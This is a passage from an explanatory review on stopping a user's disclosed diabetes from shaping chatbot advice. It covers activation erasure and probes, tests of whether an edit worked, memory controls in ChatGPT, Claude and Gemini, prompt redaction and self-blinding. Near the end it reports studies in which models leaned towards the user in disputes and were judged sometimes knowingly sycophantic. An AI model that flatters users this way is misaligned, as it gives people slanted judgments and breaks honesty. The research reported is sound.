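With β = 1, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074 and perplexity rose only to 3.81. Adding a fixed direction did almost as well, with toxicity of 0.076 and perplexity of 4.03.

This repair weakens the guarantee. With β = 1, the formula is the same as

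h′ = d(z, c′) + [h − d(z, c)]

The part in brackets is the reconstruction error. Any information about the attribute in that error goes back into the activation, much as information can survive in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. Even after full replacement, new classifiers could still detect toxicity 77.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% before the edit and 50% by chance. A prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time, so erasing toxicity completely would have meant losing information about the topic. An edit to erase diabetes would face the same problem with conversations about food.

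In another test, Llama-2-7B continued biographies while the edit switched the person's gender. Words marking the original gender disappeared, and perplexity rose only from 2.28 to 2.46. But words marking the other gender became more common, so the edit replaced the attribute rather than erasing it. For diabetes, an editor could train the autoencoder on conversations with and without the disclosure and set c′ to "not disclosed" instead of "no diabetes".

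Both tests edited only the final layer, so that attention could not undo the edit. As with Steerling's concept module, an edit that late may change an answer's wording but not its substance.

The closest use of erasure on health text is in *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain models' predictions. *LIBERTy* applied LEACE to symptoms in a disease-detection task and compared predictions before and after the erasure to estimate how much each symptom mattered. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each text again became a single averaged embedding. The output was a predicted disease, so the experiment did not test whether a model can still write good advice after the edit.

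## Checking whether the influence is gone

An edit can stop a chatbot from mentioning diabetes while the diagnosis still shapes its advice. Asking the chatbot whether the diagnosis influenced its answer doesn't help, since the clinical models in the hospital-notes study never gave race as a reason, even when researchers had strengthened a race feature. Anyone making such an edit needs four tests, listed here in a sensible order for running them.

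| Test | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with and without the diagnosis while the edit is on | The diagnosis does not shift the measured property by more than the test can detect | Smaller shifts, other properties, other kinds of request |
| Ask questions that need the information the edit should keep | The model still uses that information | The diagnosis may still influence other answers |
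| Train a fresh probe on the edited activations | That kind of probe cannot find the diagnosis at that layer and token | A stronger probe might, or the same probe elsewhere in the model |
| Restore or amplify what remains of the diagnosis and see whether answers change | The remaining signal does not move answers at that strength | Other strengths and layers |

An edit should be judged by the comparison of answers and the check on needed information, because the answers are what the user receives. The results of a probe or a steering test should not change that judgment, since a model may carry information it never uses. They can only indicate that the influence might return in a conversation nobody has tried.

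### How many conversations the comparison takes

The test compares the chatbot's answers in matched conversations, with and without the diagnosis, while the edit is on. Running the same conversations with the edit off shows how much the diagnosis influenced the answers.

Removing a random direction is a useful control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this control in an 80-layer model. The random removal changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. A change in wording therefore doesn't show that an edit has worked. The editor has to score a particular property of the answers, such as whether a training schedule leads up to a full marathon.

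Both versions should also run on the same hardware. Simai and colleagues had an unedited model always choose its most probable next token, which should give identical texts every time. When they switched to another type of graphics processor, 232 of 1,000 texts changed because of tiny rounding differences.

Suppose the chatbot recommends the full marathon about half the time. The number of conversations needed in each arm, with the diagnosis and without it, is roughly

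n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of "yes" answers and d is the gap to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p = 0.5, the formula reduces to about 3.92 / d². Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 390 conversations per arm, and a 2-point gap takes about 9,800.

A user who started five chats a day would need almost 11 years to collect both arms of the larger test, and half of those chats would have to come from an otherwise identical user without diabetes. One person can notice that a chatbot has become much more timid, but checking for a small remaining influence requires a company or research group that can automate the conversations. Those conversations should also cover many different requests, because 9,800 answers about one marathon are weak evidence of how the chatbot handles cover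 letters.

Failing to find a gap does not prove that the gap is small. To show that it is small, the editor should calculate a confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies within the limit in the specification. If none of n letters mentions diabetes, the true rate of mentions is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A user who tolerates at most one mention in a thousand letters to employers therefore needs a test of about 3,000 letters with no mentions.

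### Testing what should survive

Each entry in the specification's list of information to keep can be turned into test questions, such as "How does insulin lower blood glucose?" The tests should also include the message from someone who feels shaky while writing a cover letter, to check that suppression switches off in time.

If the answers get worse after the edit, the cause could be the missing diagnosis or general damage to the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removed grammatical information from BERT, used two controls to distinguish these causes. It removed the same number of random directions from the model's representations for comparison, and it gave the removed information back to the model explicitly to see whether performance recovered.

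These controls can expose a bad edit. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared ways of removing information. In two of three cases, random removal hurt the model more than iterative nullspace projection did, so the harm from the projection was weak evidence about the information it targeted. This did not happen with LEACE or with a simpler projection based on averages, and the models recovered better after those edits when they were given the information back.

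For diabetes, the editor could add "Plan this meal for someone with type 1 diabetes" to the prompt while the edit is on. A good plan would indicate that the edit had removed the fact about the user but left the chatbot able to use such a fact, while a poor plan would suggest that the edit had damaged that ability.

It helps to look at an edit's effect on bias together with its effect on the model's abilities. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) plots each ablation in two Gemma 2 models by how much it changes bias about professions and how much it changes the model's ability to recognise demographic groups from names. A similar chart for diabetes could plot the remaining effect on marathon goals against accuracy on medical questions. This would make it easy to spot an edit that removes the effect by making the model worse at medicine.

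### Hidden or removed

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) warned early, in *Lipstick on a Pig*, that removing an attribute by one measure may only hide it. They studied word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older software used to represent words. A 2016 method had tried to remove gender bias by setting each word's score along the direction between "he" and "she" to zero, except for words such as "mother". The bias was gone as measured by that score.

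Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each gender and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. They then trained a new classifier on 1,000 words, and it correctly identified the original lean of 88.9% of 4,000 other words, down from 98.3%. A different method, which trained embeddings from scratch to concentrate gender in a single number, did no better overall. With that number removed, the groups still matched the original lean for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier was right for 96.5%.

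Removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. After the gender direction was removed, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Mentions of insulin pumps, glucose tablets and carbohydrate counts could likewise stay close together after someone removes the direction for diabetes.

Some of this closeness is worth keeping because it is part of what the words mean. For example, the words most strongly associated with women included "mums" and "breastfeeding". So if a newly trained probe succeeds, it may be detecting the diagnosis itself or only information that legitimately goes with it. Comparing users with and without the diagnosis who state the same needs helps to distinguish these two cases.

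Current language models show the same problem. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe used, then trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe matched the original accuracy in every case, even after Jiang deleted all the directions the old probe had used. An unchanged answer after such a deletion therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the attribute, because the activations still encode it. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection instead, comparing it with the removal of equally many random directions, and found that most of the model's task performance depended on representations that had looked irrelevant.

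A probe can miss information that remains after an edit. A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses, so the editor should try both. Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers, trained it three times from different starting points and reported the best result, but their probes still missed information. After one affine edit, the probes identified toxic prompts 71.3% of the time. When the researchers reversed the edit with a formula, which cannot add information about the prompts, new probes reached 84.9%.

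An edit can also make an attribute easier for a probe to detect. Simai and colleagues used four methods to switch a person's gender in Llama-2-7B's final activations. With each method, the model favoured words for the new gender in 81% to 99% of cases. Newly trained probes identified the original gender 78.1% of the time before the edit and between 89% and 99% of the time after three of the methods. Only the researchers' own method lowered the rate, to 63.3%. This is probably because the other methods shift women's and men's biographies differently, so the shift itself reveals the original gender. A diabetes edit that ran only for people with diabetes could reveal their condition in the same way. Applying the edit to every conversation would avoid this.

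### Equal mortgage decisions, unequal activations

Tripathy and Buckmann provide the fullest example of a model that passes the comparison of answers while an attribute remains active inside it. They studied Gemma 3 12B without editing it first. Google had already trained the model to follow instructions and avoid bias, and they asked whether race could still affect its mortgage decisions.

The two applications in each of the 1,500 pairs had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, so only the race suggested by the name differed. The model could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny. It approved 27.27% of the White applicants and 27.13% of the Black applicants. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White applicant in 12 and the Black applicant in 10. The model's confidence in its decisions did not differ reliably by race either.

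Pairing made this test sensitive. The model's decision depended only on which letter had the higher score, so random word choice played no part, and 1,478 pairs gave identical results. The data are compatible with a true gap of at most about three-quarters of a percentage point, whereas two separate groups of 1,500 applicants would have left a margin of error of about 3 points. An editor can gain the same advantage for diabetes by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, though most advice isn't a single letter.

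Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the model's last-token activation for each White applicant from its activation for the matching Black applicant, then averaged the differences. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. It was still only about 1% of the size of the activations themselves. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference.

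The researchers then took 32 White applicants whom the model had approved and added the average difference, multiplied by up to 40, to their activations. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing Black applicants' activations towards the White average had little effect, and pushes in either direction rarely turned denials into approvals.

Steering did little in the late layers, although the difference there was large. Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether that difference was just noise by copying it into layer 24. The difference from layer 46, multiplied by ten, reversed all 32 approvals. They conclude that the model keeps amplifying information about race while its later layers learn not to use it. The copied differences worked better than layer 24's own, but they were also longer, so the same multiplier made a larger change.

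Two other models also made nearly equal decisions while their internal differences grew. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked in later layers and mostly reversed decisions about Black applicants. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering left less than half the probability on the two permitted letters, so the resulting decisions meant little.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the signal in four layers of Gemma, checking for features that differed between the groups after accounting for credit score and the other financial details. None of the leading features had a meaning related to race. The model may spread race over many features, or autoencoders with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. Either way, finding no feature labelled "diabetes" would not show that an edit had removed the diagnosis.

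### What a fortyfold push can show

Changing the name on an application moves the activation by one average difference. The weakest push in the mortgage experiment was five times as large, and the strongest was 40 times as large, roughly 40% of the activation's length. Swapping only the names changed 22 decisions, and the changes did not clearly favor either group.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure the dose of such pushes on a scale where +1 is the activation for the original prompt, −1 is the activation for its opposite version and 0 is halfway between them. Adding the difference once moves the activation from +1 to −1, and adding it 40 times moves it to −79. The scale applies only roughly here, because Ahmad and colleagues worked with single neurons and pairs of true and false statements. But in their four models, effects were nearly proportional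 to the dose only between +1 and −1, and levelled off beyond that.

Pushing a representation far outside its natural range can activate parts of the model that ordinary inputs leave inactive, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that successful steering identifies a way to control a model. Showing that the model uses the same concept in its own computation requires separate evidence.

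Tripathy and Buckmann's comparison with same-race names partly answers this objection, since differences between those names reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were shorter, so multiplying them by 40 produced a smaller change. A random vector of the same length as the racial difference would be a fairer control.

The mortgage experiment is good evidence that information about race survives in a form that can change decisions. But it gives little reason to think race changes ordinary decisions on applications like these, because a direct test on the 1,500 pairs showed almost no effect. The surviving information matters mainly if conditions change. The hiring models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompts included realistic details about the employer.

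To test whether the remaining trace of a diagnosis matters, an editor should therefore start with interventions of natural strength. With the edit on, the editor can patch activations from the matching neutral conversation into the one that mentions diabetes and check whether the marathon goal changes. Stronger interventions can follow, to show how much margin there is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how to check that an intervention is realistic. It compared altered activations in Gemma 3 with the ordinary variation across 3,000 trials and found that both their directions and their lengths stayed within the normal range.

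### How a removed diagnosis comes back

An edit can pass a probe test in the layer it changes and still fail later in the model. The diagnosis remains in the context, so attention can retrieve it again. Simai and colleagues found that this partly undid edits to earlier layers.

*Amnesic Probing* had reported a form of this recovery in BERT. The researchers removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the input included the word itself and the edit was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers recovered much less after early edits when the word was masked, which suggests that they had been using the word to rebuild the information.

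The information can return even at an edited token. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that an edit changes the residual stream at only one point. Later layers read the edited stream, but they write to the full stream, including the direction the edit cleared. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its direction in all 80 layers to prevent this.

By contrast, information that an edit adds can fade in later layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a direction into a model and followed it through the later layers. The added part shrank layer by layer, and the residual stream became more like the unedited one. A test that measures an edit only in the layer where it is made may therefore overstate its effect on the answer.

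The effect of an edit can depend heavily on where it is made. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on small models trained to match opening and closing brackets. Probes could read information about the brackets from the residual stream, but removing it there did not reduce the models' accuracy. Accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked attention to the bracket that the model had to match.

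Blocking attention to the word "diabetes" is an alternative to subtracting a direction, but the information soon spreads to other words. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that when models repeat a name from earlier in a text, the words around the name need only one or two layers of attention to pick up information critical for repeating it. By the middle of a chatbot's layers, several tokens after "diabetes" may carry the diagnosis, and blocking attention to that one word would leave the others available.

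How much an edit removes also matters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that pass a text through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing a single concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, because later passes rebuilt it. Removing ten directions that together captured much of the activation left only 6 answers intact. The number of directions alone does not explain this loss, since removing ten directions for randomly chosen words left 87% to 97% of answers intact across the models tested. But the ten directions that captured much of the activation also held much more than one concept, so an equally broad edit for diabetes might also remove information about the marathon.

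These results favour editing every token in every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring experiments. They also suggest training new probes on the layers after the edit and on the tokens of the answer. If a probe can't detect the diagnosis where the edit is applied but one can ten layers later, the model has probably recovered the diagnosis from somewhere else.

### Why other components seem to compensate

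*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model could cause another to compensate, which preserved part of the model's original behaviour. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some of this compensation to a rescaling step that can magnify the remaining contributions when one disappears. On average, the rescaling made up for around 30% of the direct effect of a removed attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer.

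Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent repair is the loss of an opposing effect that existed before the edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one component adds 10 points to the score for cautious advice and another subtracts 3 because it opposes the first in a fixed proportion, for a total of 7. Removing the first component's signal also reduces the subtraction to zero, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The 3-point difference comes from the end of that subtraction, though it looks as if the second component is compensating for the edit.

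Of 81 such directions tested in four models that judged whether statements were true or false, 52 opposed the main signal in this way, 16 reinforced it, and 13 had no reliable relationship with it. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked, far less than would be expected from the earlier study.

If this account also holds for attributes of the user, compensation is a problem mainly for edits that go too far. Setting the main signal to its neutral value would also bring the opposing components to neutral. Reversing the signal would reverse their effect, as happened in Gemma 2 9B, where one component went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it. An ablation at several times the exact strength, like some in the film experiments, may therefore cancel part of its own effect.

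Compensation may be harder to avoid when the model infers an attribute from hints. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, asked three models to name a patient's race from sentences in hospital notes that hinted at it through language or country, such as a need for a Spanish interpreter. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

Hu and colleagues then reversed the influence of selected neurons in cases where the models had made their most common mistake. Reversing neurons associated with explicit racial labels eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models, but reversing those associated with languages and countries left some of the wrong answers in place. They suggest that other parts of the network partly compensated, because many parts can support a hint as broad as a language or country. They did not test this directly, and reversing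 the label neurons may have worked better because the task was to write a label. Still, an edit that works when a user writes "I have type 1 diabetes" could leave more of the condition's influence in place when the only evidence is a mention of an insulin pump.

A model can even recover partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, such as standing and sitting when the question was about probability. In 3.8% of the steered trials, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer while still being steered. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. Instructing the large model to get back on track if it went off-topic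 raised its rate to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could interfere with helpful steering. Removing a diagnosis is less noticeable than adding an unrelated topic, so it may cause fewer restarts. But the study counted only recoveries stated explicitly in the answer, and a schedule could drift back towards a 10-kilometre race without any such statement. The comparison should therefore cover whole answers and several further turns of the conversation, with the edit on throughout.

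## Removing the information before the model reads it

After an edit removes a diagnosis from the model's activations, the diagnosis can return because the words that revealed it are still in the context. Users and developers can instead change the text the model reads, which requires no access to the activations. They can tell the model to ignore the condition, change the chatbot's memory settings, redact the prompt, or give the question to a copy of the model whose context doesn't include the condition. Editing the activations is worthwhile only where it works better than these methods.

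### Telling the model to ignore the condition

Anyone can type "Ignore my diabetes" into a chatbot. In the film and hospital experiments, instructions like this sometimes worked better than an edit and sometimes pushed the answers in the wrong direction. Christian and Mazor (2026) used race and gender to find out why these instructions are unreliable in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

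The researchers wrote 65 scenarios in which a model makes a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with "yes" always the favourable answer. Each scenario had eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races. A ninth version mentioned neither gender nor race and used "they" throughout, and the model's answer to it is its *blinded* answer. The researchers measured answers by the yes/no gap, the logarithm of the odds of "yes", and calculated how far each was from the blinded answer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, both now old.

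| Prompt | Average distance from the blinded answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance from the blinded answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender given, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 3.85 means the odds of "yes" rose or fell by a factor of about 47. This may not change the decision, because a model that was already almost certain may only become more certain. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the instruction that described the goal most exactly moved them furthest.

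The same instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. That might satisfy an employer, but a user with diabetes wants the answer they would have received without the diagnosis, so distance from the blinded answer is the better measure for them. Part of the extra distance arose because both models became more favourable to everyone when told to ignore race and gender. Some biases also reversed. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 without an instruction and disfavoured them by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

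Christian and Mazor compare the failure to hindsight bias in people, who cannot reconstruct what they would have guessed before they learned an outcome. A model that has read an applicant's race has to estimate how much that information changed its answer and then correct by the same amount. A chatbot told to disregard diabetes when writing a marathon schedule would have to estimate how much the diagnosis had slowed the target pace. The instruction also adds another mention of diabetes to the context.

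### What ends up in memory

Much of a chatbot's information about a user's health comes from memory, and users seldom put it there themselves. Without being asked, ChatGPT had created 96% of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined. About 7% of the entries contained special-category data under EU law, which includes religion, ethnicity and health, and 61% of those contained health information. These health entries made up roughly 4% of the total but belonged to 35% of the participants. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

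Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found no explicit request behind 95% of them. Their figure of 41% for entries that disclosed health information is misleading, because most of those entries recorded an age, a gender or a job. The labelling model must also have given more than half of those entries its lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health data. Entries about symptoms or stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness and HIV, made up 3.7% of the total, close to the figure from Dash and colleagues' smaller sample.

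A few entries are very specific. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* is a quick first analysis of 12,112 memory entries, apparently from the same 766 users. Medical records appeared in 23 of the entries, including a list of six psychiatric and other medicines, most with doses. If someone deleted an entry naming their depression but left a list like that, the model could still infer the diagnosis. Nearly 6% of the entries identified people other than the user, such as children and spouses, so the memory may include a daughter's diabetes as well as the user's own.

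Zaman and Hoque describe memory entries that recorded a temporary symptom, such as a cough with a fever, as an ongoing condition. In Dash and colleagues' study, a judge model rated 9% of memory entries as weakly supported or unsupported by the user's messages, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see.

OpenAI has said it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks. These audits show that the training did not always work, and OpenAI's current help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory. All three analyses cover the older design, in which memory was a list of separate entries. According to Zaman and Hoque, the file users can export from ChatGPT no longer seems to contain memory entries, so researchers cannot repeat the audits in the same way on the newer design.

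### Memory controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

In ChatGPT, the same fact can be in several places, and each control reaches only some of them. OpenAI's help page describes what each action leaves behind:

| Action | What remains |
|---|---|
| Delete a chat | Any separate saved memory that ChatGPT created from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
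| Choose "Don't mention this again" | The original chat, file or email |
| Turn memory off | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Delete the memory summary and turn memory off | Past chats |
| Disconnect an app such as Gmail | Past chats that already used its content |

To remove a diagnosis completely, the user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, all current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Reading the summary afterwards does not confirm that the diagnosis is gone, because the summary can omit details that ChatGPT still uses. ChatGPT may list the sources of a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that this list can also be incomplete.

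For a single task, a *temporary chat* is easier. If the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting, ChatGPT leaves out existing memories and custom instructions, and the chat creates no new memories. OpenAI makes an exception for limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. The user cannot change this setting during the conversation. A temporary chat would work well for the cover letter, although the user would have to supply their work history again.

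Claude has the opposite default and saves health information only if the user opts in. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, the same setting covers race, religion, politics and similar topics. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves such information, and it saves nothing from earlier conversations. In informal tests, Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's notices did not always appear. Claude's users can also read, edit and delete its memory files, which are organised by topic.

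Because one setting covers all these topics, someone who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy for recipes also has to let it remember their religion, or delete that file later. The announcement includes no rule for proxies, so a note that the user likes to eat at fixed times might count as an ordinary preference, even if the reason is diabetes.

Google began rolling out an editable memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a summary that sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and includes a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that if human reviewers have read a chat, Google can keep it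 for up to three years even after the user deletes it. This retention is a privacy concern, but a stored chat can affect an answer only if the software puts its content back into the model's context.

None of these settings affects what the user writes in the current conversation. They also apply regardless of the task, so deleting diabetes from memory keeps it out of the next meal plan, where it is relevant, as well as the next cover letter.

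### Redacting the prompt

*Redaction* means deleting or rewriting the parts of a conversation that reveal the condition before the model receives them. When it works, it works exactly. Suppose software changes "I have type 1 diabetes. Write my cover letter" to "Write my cover letter". The model now receives the same text as it would from a user who never mentioned diabetes, so

influence on f = (average of f for the redacted text) − (average of f for the same text) = 0

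for every property f of the answer. Anyone can check this by comparing the two prompts, whereas checking an edited model takes hundreds or thousands of conversations.

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a redaction tool meant to keep sensitive facts out of a chatbot's memory. It uses a language model to rewrite a message so that the message no longer describes the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the sensitive fact to the user. The rewrites also lost some of the original meaning. Even the best version averaged only 0.59 in similarity to the user's message, where 1 is identical, though removing the personal fact accounts for part of that difference.

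The rewritten question is still about cannabis, so the model may infer why somebody is asking. Sometimes a rewrite can't avoid this, as with the question about taking an insulin pump through an airport scanner.

In other cases a careful rewrite can remove the proxy and keep the useful part. In the invented dinner example, the sentence about the pump alarm was enough to reveal the condition. Replacing it with "I slept badly" would hide the condition but keep the reason for suggesting a quick meal. Software that searches for a list of medical words could not make this change. The rewrite would need a second language model, and whenever that model missed a proxy, the prompt would still reveal the condition.

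The original text also has to be removed from the conversation. Christian and Mazor tested a conversation that contained the full scenario, followed by a version without race or gender that appeared to be the model's own rewrite. They then told the model to consider only the rewrite. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the answers were further from the blinded ones than with no intervention. The distance was 3.81 in Qwen, nearly three times as large, and 7.25 in GPT-4.1, nearly twice as large. Asking a chatbot to restate a question without the diagnosis and then answer it is therefore a poor method. It is better to paste the restated question into a new conversation.

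Redaction does the most harm when part of the task depends on the condition. If a user with diabetes asks for a marathon schedule and the diabetes is redacted, the model may set a suitably ambitious goal, but the schedule will contain no advice on blood glucose. If the user later writes that they feel shaky, the model will lack the information that makes low blood glucose a likely cause. Kempermann and colleagues found that generic answers to vulnerable users received low safety ratings, which suggests that such omissions can seriously reduce safety.

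### Asking a copy that never saw the condition

A chatbot that knows about the condition can still get an answer that doesn't depend on it by sending a redacted question to a fresh copy of the same model. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. They gave each model a tool that lets it start a new conversation with a copy of itself. The model writes a prompt for the copy, reads the reply and answers the user. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether to publish a photographer's picture. It sent the copy all the relevant details but left out the photographer's race and gender.

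The models rarely used the tool unprompted. When the scenario gave race and gender but no instruction about bias, GPT-4.1 called its copy in 3% of cases and Qwen never did. The wording of an instruction made a large difference:

| Instruction | Qwen called the copy | GPT-4.1 called the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
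| Answer as if you didn't know them | 8% | 35% |

Even when the models called a copy, they often revealed what they were supposed to hide. With the last two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it used "he" or "she" in 33% and 18% of its calls. Qwen used them in 78% and 65%. Sometimes a model also left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

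Christian and Mazor therefore tested the final step separately. They wrote the redacted prompts themselves, placed the copy's reply in the conversation and measured what the model then told the user. Both models mostly repeated the copy's decision. Under all three instructions, the answers were closer to the blinded ones than without intervention, and no significant bias by race or gender remained. This was the best result of any method in the study, but it depends on redaction that the models could not yet do reliably. Developers would do better to have separate software prepare the prompt and call the copy every time.

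A second experiment shows what can go wrong after a good redaction. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to do the dishes. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Both models leaned strongly towards the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user.

The copies saw the same accounts with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Qwen showed a similar difference. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation, which requires no intention, is that the redacted labels were still in the main model's context and continued to affect its answer. On either explanation, a model whose context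 includes the condition should not give the final answer to any question that the condition is not meant to affect. If the software passes the copy's answer straight to the user, the redacted words cannot influence it.

This suggests a way to handle the marathon schedule:

1. The software sends the copy the user's running history and goal, without the diagnosis.
2. The copy writes the schedule.
3. The chatbot that knows about the diabetes adds instructions for checking blood glucose and carrying carbohydrates.
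4. The software checks that the race distance, target time and weekly mileage are unchanged, and asks the user about any change the chatbot thinks is medically necessary.

Christian and Mazor tested only single-word decisions and did not test health conditions, so it is not known whether this method would work for a long document. It also takes longer and costs more, because the model runs at least twice. A user can try a simple version by asking for the schedule in an unpersonalised temporary chat, then pasting it into an ordinary chat and asking for safety advice.

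### What the topic gives away

Removing every mention of a condition still leaves the topic of the conversation, and the topic alone can change later answers. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used about 34,500 chatbot conversations from two collections in which users had reported attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity. After each conversation, the researchers asked three open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters 50 questions in each of five areas: salaries, state benefits, law, politics and medicine. The models answered with a salary or with "yes" or "no".

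The groups received nearly the same advice. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between the most distinct groups, and the share of "yes" answers by at most 5 percentage points. Between individual conversations, the differences reached $20,000 and 50 points. The models also seemed to infer little about who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two of the smaller models performed poorly too. Earlier studies had found much more accurate inferences, but mostly in conversations that researchers or language models had written.

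Conversation topics predicted the advice better than the users' attributes did. Llama recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about budgets or looking for work. People who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, for no obvious reason. Younger users received slightly lower salary recommendations partly because they talked more about looking for work, which can lower the recommendation even if the model does not infer their age.

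The measured effect of topic depends on how topics are defined. In one collection, most conversations began with one of 560 prepared prompts. A formula based mainly on these prompts explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, but that figure may reflect the prompts' exact wording as well as their subject. The other collection had 22 broad topics, and Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed by an average of about $1,680 if they had discussed different topics and about $1,500 if they had discussed the same one. Belonging to different groups added at most $14 to the difference. Broad topics therefore mattered more than group membership, but most of the variation had other causes. Topics are also only partial proxies for users' attributes, since accounting for topics reduced the measured influence of those attributes by about 14%.

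None of these attributes was an illness. Diabetes is probably linked much more closely to what a person discusses than age is to job hunting, so a long conversation about glucose meters could affect a later answer even if the user never states the diagnosis. Editing the activations might not prevent this, because the topic could change the answer without the model inferring anything about the user. Removing the direction for "this user has diabetes" would then leave the effect in place. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried telling the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics, but this helped only with political questions. Starting a new conversation with memory off removes the old topic and the rest of the earlier conversation.

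### Comparing the alternatives with internal editing

For a cover letter, an unpersonalised chat already does what the user wants, and editing the activations could at best match it. Editing may have an advantage when the revealing words have to stay. In principle, it could let the model read a question about an insulin pump without inferring that the user has diabetes, which deleting text cannot do. The hiring experiments came closest to this by suppressing race inferred from a candidate's college, but no experiment described here has done it for a user's illness.

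| Means | Access needed | Completeness | Selectivity | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the condition | An ordinary chat | Unreliable; can reduce, increase or reverse the influence | Can name particular tasks and effects, but the model may not comply | Hard; requires many matched conversations |
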